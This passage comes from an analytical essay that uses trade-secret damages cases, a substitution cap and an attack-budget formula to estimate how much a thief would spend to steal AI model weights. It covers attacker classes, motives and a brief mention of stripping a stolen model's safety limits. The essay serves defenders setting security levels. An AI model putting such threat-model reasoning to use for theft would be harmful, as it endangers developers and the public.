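The figures range from $150m to nearly $3.4bn, a 23-fold difference, and exemplary damages could raise the top figure to about $10.1bn. The choice of measure matters relatively little for a three-month head start, where the highest result is less than three times the lowest, but it matters more for a 26-month head start, where the highest is more than eight times the lowest.

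A court could not add the rows together. Greenberg Traurig describes a 2025 appeal in which a jury had awarded a company $14.8m for unfair competition and another $11.1m for trade-secret theft, both based on the same $14.8m profit. The appeals court told the company to give up the $11.1m or accept a new trial on damages.

The next table shows how much the rival's profit due to the weights, $300m in the basic calculation, changes when one input varies at a time. The ranges for the share and the margin are assumptions.

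| Input changed | Range | Resulting profit |
|---|---|---|
| Head start | 3 to 26 months | $300m–$2,600m |
| Share of profit due to the weights | 20% to 80% | $120m–$480m |
| Rival's profit margin | 20% to 60% | $150m–$450m |

The head start has by far the largest effect, but 26 months is probably too long for an AI model. Intersil could keep selling the same sensor for years, whereas a stolen model has to compete with newer ones. If the rival's revenue from the model halved every six months, about $1.1bn of its revenue over a 26-month head start would be due to the weights, instead of $2.6bn. Varying the head start would then change the result about fourfold, as much as varying the share due to the weights does.

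The rival's revenue could vary even more from one thief to another. A company with $600m in yearly sales would owe a tenth as much in profits as one with $6bn that stole the same file. But a court can usually find a defendant's revenue in its accounts. It has to estimate the head start and the share due to the weights by imagining what would have happened without the theft, so the two sides' experts would probably disagree most about those two estimates.

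Avoided development cost is the only measure in the first results table that doesn't change with the length of the head start, so it is the highest figure for a three-month head start and the lowest for a 26-month one. A developer whose model others will soon match therefore has the most reason to claim it, although appeals courts disagree about when an owner can recover it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where many leading AI companies are based, left that question open in *Comet v. XP*.

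## Where the comparison with model weights fails

A court applying these measures would have a named rival in front of it, along with the rival's accounts. A company deciding how well to guard its weights has neither, and it needs to know how much an attacker would spend to get them. Past cases seem to offer an answer, through an argument with two premises:

1. The sums in past cases track what the stolen secrets were worth to the thieves.
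2. Model weights resemble those secrets.

Past sums would indicate what an attacker would pay for weights if both premises were true, but both have large exceptions. Some of these exceptions make past sums too high an estimate, and others make them too low.

### How far past sums track a thief's gain

Most of the sums in the earlier cases measured something other than the thief's gain, such as SK's need to keep its American factories open. A defender of the argument can leave those out. Hytera's $272.1m profit on its radios and the $400m that Jinhua agreed to pay for a memory-chip process are evidence of what technology was worth to a company that planned to use it.

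That reply supports the premise only for a few companies that made products for sale, not for thieves with other aims. Gong's restitution, for example, doesn't indicate what a foreign air force would have paid for the missile-detection designs he stole.

### A product that works on arrival

Stolen designs usually need a lot more work. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but China has struggled to upgrade its fighter jets to match American ones. Gilli and Gilli (2019) also write in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* that a country that steals plans must still go through long and costly trial and error. Much of what engineers know comes from practice and isn't in the files.

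Using stolen weights takes much less of this know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model, or adapt it with further training, without doing the original research. The copy is exact, so it works as well as the original. Jinhua would have needed a working factory to use Micron's process documents. A thief should therefore pay more for weights than for plans that would cost as much to recreate.

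This difference is smaller for stolen software, so the Sinovel and Hytera cases are closer precedents for weights than the cases involving memory chips or Google's data-centre designs. But Hytera still needed factories and dealers to profit from the code.

### Uses that no court prices

Courts count sales, profits and saved costs, but a thief may want model weights for uses that these measures don't capture. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the models AI companies keep for internal use will be particularly valuable targets for China, because they are likely to be good at autonomous decision-making, software engineering and scientific research. An article on the legal site Just Security raises the concern that abilities Chinese companies copy from American models could end up in military and intelligence systems.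 Banerjee's informal blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* adds mass surveillance and weapons development, for which a thief could first train away the model's safety limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that such a thief would lack developers' legal, commercial and reputational reasons to deploy a model safely.

Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research itself. If a model made research five times faster, a country that was behind could do a year's work in about ten weeks. That is an upper limit, because AI research also requires experiments, and a better model does not supply the chips to run them.

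These uses may add little to the value of weights, though the amount is unknown. An intelligence agency that wants to translate intercepted messages may find that a free model does it nearly as well as the stolen one. The agency should pay extra only for tasks at which the stolen model is much better than what it already has.

### The cost of running a stolen model

According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they are in use, a competitor could offer a stolen model to customers "at negligible marginal cost". Ord (2025) argues nearly the opposite in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing power used to train each new model but use a hundred times more to run it, so that it can work longer on each answer. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a model of a fixed standard,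 and that cost falls about fourfold a year as chips and methods improve. At that rate, a saving of $500m shrinks to $250m in six months and to about $31m in two years. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which would cost much more than training it if the thief served close to as many users as the leading companies do.

Ord's assumption that training would stop growing looks wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year, so the newest weights have become more expensive to recreate. But his point about running costs doesn't depend on that assumption. In the imaginary theft, the rival's costs on three months of sales were $900m. Even if only half of that went on computing power, that half would exceed the $400m in development costs that the theft saved.

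Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading model with downloadable weights, has 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If each takes up one byte, the file is 3 terabytes. A thief whose AI chips held 200 gigabytes each would need at least 15 of them to load one copy, and many more to serve customers. Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The established company in the imaginary theft gained $300m, so a thief that could serve only a tenth as many customers would gain about $30m.

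Ord's argument applies to thieves who want to use the model on a large scale. An intelligence agency might need a few hundred copies rather than millions, so a shortage of chips limits a model's commercial value more than its value for espionage. However, a state that wanted to speed up its AI research would probably need a lot of computing power too.

### No next model, and a short life

Someone who steals a model's weights gets that model but not the ability to build the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights with "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that developers use to build models. A stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief may be able to infer some of those techniques from the weights, but Banerjee thinks the thief would learn little beyond the model's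 architecture (how its parts fit together).

Motorola's source code differed from model weights because engineers could read it and build on it. A court has ordered Hytera to pay for using the code in newer radios too. A thief can prolong the useful life of stolen weights by training them further, but competitors will release better models in the meantime.

According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the theft of weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". For models already on sale, the lead is more likely to be months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best downloadable models with the best closed models on public sale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score matched one that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Five well-known downloadable models were between 64 and 175 days behind on the day their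 weights were released.

These lags may understate a thief's lead. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so someone who stole an unreleased model could be further ahead. Models with equal scores may also differ in usefulness. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think newer models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as closed ones. Downloadable models have therefore become more realistic substitutes, even though the measured lag has not changed much.

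### The substitution cap

A rational thief should pay no more to steal a model than the cheapest other way to get similar capability would cost, however much the stolen model would earn. That cost includes the price of the substitute and whatever the thief would lose by waiting for it or by using a weaker model. This substitution cap extends the earlier comparison, which weighed stealing software against writing it, to several alternatives.

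Suppose using a newly released model would be worth $800m to a thief, after running costs. All the figures in this table are assumptions.

| Other route | Price | Loss from delay or lower quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a comparable downloadable model | $0 | $300m | $300m |
| Train a model on the original's answers (distillation) | $50m | $200m | $250m |
| Train a model from scratch | $500m | $150m | $650m |

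The cap is $250m, less than a third of what the model would be worth to the thief.

Downloading is the easiest of these routes to price, because the weights are free. Someone who lacks the hardware can rent access instead. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot, charges half as much for it as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only slightly higher in independent tests. For many purposes, the cheapest substitute for stealing a closed model may be paying for access to it, if its developer permits the use and the customer doesn't mind being visible to the developer.

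The value of distillation is harder to judge. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that American AI companies and officials worry that foreign competitors use it to train cheaper, faster alternatives. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation does give Chinese companies a clear boost, but that several other factors matter at least as much, including their own scientists' innovations. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, expects attackers will sometimes still want the actual weights because a distilled copy won't be good enough. If so, the $200m loss in the table is too low for some thieves, and their cap is higher.

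Training from scratch is also cheaper for a follower than for a pioneer. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several competitors produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* by the research group Epoch AI. But Epoch AI doubts that learning from others can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. A thief with few chips can't train a comparable model from scratch.

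The cap depends on what the thief wants the model for. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, before releasing its weights. If a thief wanted that ability and neither a downloadable model nor distillation could supply it, training from scratch would be the only substitute left in the table, and the cap would rise to $650m. If the thief could not train such a model either, substitutes would set no limit, and the theft could be worth the full $800m. Unreleased models are more likely to lack substitutes, partly because outsiders can't distil a model whose answers they can't buy.

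### Thieves nobody can sue

SK, Hytera and Sinovel agreed to pay or lost in court because they had factories, customers or other interests within reach of American law. A foreign intelligence agency or an anonymous group may have no such interests. Schechter and Smith (2003) note in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* that a thief in a foreign jurisdiction may be difficult to catch and convict. A thief beyond the reach of American courts would not have to settle a lawsuit or hand over its accounts, so the public would never learn what the thief thought the weights were worth.

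A state that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly. Banerjee argues that a developer could easily recognise its own model if a state released it or sold access to it, and that exposure would harm the state diplomatically. Secret use produces no sales for a court to count, so the record of awards and settlements might look the same as it does now even if states often stole weights.

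Trade-secret damages and settlements also leave out harm to third parties. Suppose a thief uses a stolen model in a cyberattack that costs hospitals $2bn, but takes no customers from the developer. The developer's lost profit is zero, and the thief's profit might be a few million dollars in ransom. None of the usual measures of damages includes the $2bn. In discussing incentives, Brundage makes the related point that a breach could harm users and national security without costing the company anything if the public never found out.

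This omission matters if the thief's purpose is to cause harm, and it matters to a government deciding how strongly to protect weights, because even a perfect estimate of their value to the thief would leave out most of the damage. It does not make past sums a worse guide to what an ordinary thief would pay, since that thief gains nothing from the hospitals' losses.

### From a value to an attack budget

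Schechter and Smith give a formula that turns a value into an attack budget. They assume a rational thief who wants money, an approach that *A Simulation Model of IS Security* traces to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Let q be the chance that the theft succeeds, V its value to the thief, r the chance of punishment and F the cost of that punishment. The thief should spend at most q × V − r × F.

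If a theft has a 20% chance of success and would be worth $500m to the thief, a rational thief would spend at most $100m on it, before accounting for penalties. A 10% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $200m lowers that limit to $80m. The limit stays at $100m for a state that no court can punish.

V should already account for substitutes. In the table of other routes, using the model was worth $800m, but substitutes capped V at $250m. At a 20% chance of success, the thief should therefore spend at most $50m (20% of $250m), not $160m (20% of $800m).

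A rational thief may also spend much less than the ceiling. Suppose that, for the $500m theft, spending $10m gives a 15% chance of success and spending $50m gives a 20% chance. The cheaper attempt has an expected profit of $65m ($75m less $10m) and the more expensive one $50m ($100m less $50m), so a rational thief would spend $10m. An employee who already has access may need to spend almost nothing, as Ding did.

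A way into a computer system may work more than once. Schechter and Smith's model divides the expected profit from one theft by the chance that each use exposes the weakness and leads to a repair. If that chance is 50%, a $100m ceiling becomes $200m. But this assumes that every theft is worth as much as the last. A second frontier model is worth little to someone who has just stolen one equally good. The higher ceiling therefore makes more sense for a thief who plans to steal successive generations of models than for one who plans to steal several companies' current models.

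Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five classes, partly by how much they can spend on a single operation. Amateurs have up to $1,000. Many leading state-sponsored groups have up to $10m, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 operations of that size a year. Only a handful of top-priority state operations have budgets of up to $1bn. An attack costing $100m would therefore be too expensive for most state-sponsored operations, but a few governments could afford it. These budgets exclude the infrastructure that states have built over decades, so a state can do more with the same money than a criminal group can.

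State spending on past operations may be better evidence of states' motives than any damages award. Brundage cites a reported cost of about $1bn for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. If the attackers expected a 50% chance of success, they must have valued success at $2bn or more to justify the expense. This is a single reported figure for sabotage rather than theft, but it shows how much a state may spend on an operation that brings in no revenue.

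Some states would plausibly pay far more to steal model weights than the weights could earn commercially. In 2024 Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* made a stronger prediction, that intelligence agencies would become willing to "pay any cost" to infiltrate AI companies. Taken literally, that is implausible, because a state that can get similar capability another way should switch once theft costs more than the alternative.

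### Correcting an award before using it

Hytera's case shows how using a damages award as V can go wrong. The table keeps the chance of success at 20%, leaves out penalties and changes only the figure used for the value of the theft.

| Figure used as the value to the thief | Value | Most the thief should spend |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's full award | $764.6m | $153m |
| Hytera's profits on the radios | $272.1m | $54m |
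| Cost of honest development, with a two-year delay | $131m | $26m |

The second row leaves out punitive damages and double counting, and the third applies the substitution cap. Together, these corrections reduce the attack budget by more than four-fifths. Hytera also earned its profits over nearly ten years, far longer than a stolen model is likely to stay ahead of its substitutes.

A settlement can understate the value of stolen technology because it is discounted for the chance that the owner would lose in court. Suppose a $300m settlement reflects a 30% chance of a $1,000m award, and that award would have measured the thief's gain. V should then be $1,000m, and the ceiling for a thief with a 20% chance of success is $200m. Using the settlement as V lowers the ceiling to $60m, because it discounts the thief's gain by the owner's odds in court even though the thief may never be sued.

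The owner's lost profits can understate or overstate the thief's gain. In the imaginary theft, the developer lost $150m and the rival gained $300m, but a thief with few chips might gain much less than the developer lost.

Even a sound estimate of what one thief gained has to be adjusted for the next thief's computing power, customers and alternatives. If the next thief is a company, its public accounts and market prices give some basis for the adjustment. For an intelligence agency, the adjustment would depend on what the agency planned to do with the model and how well its existing models could already do it, neither of which can be learned from a damages award against a radio maker.
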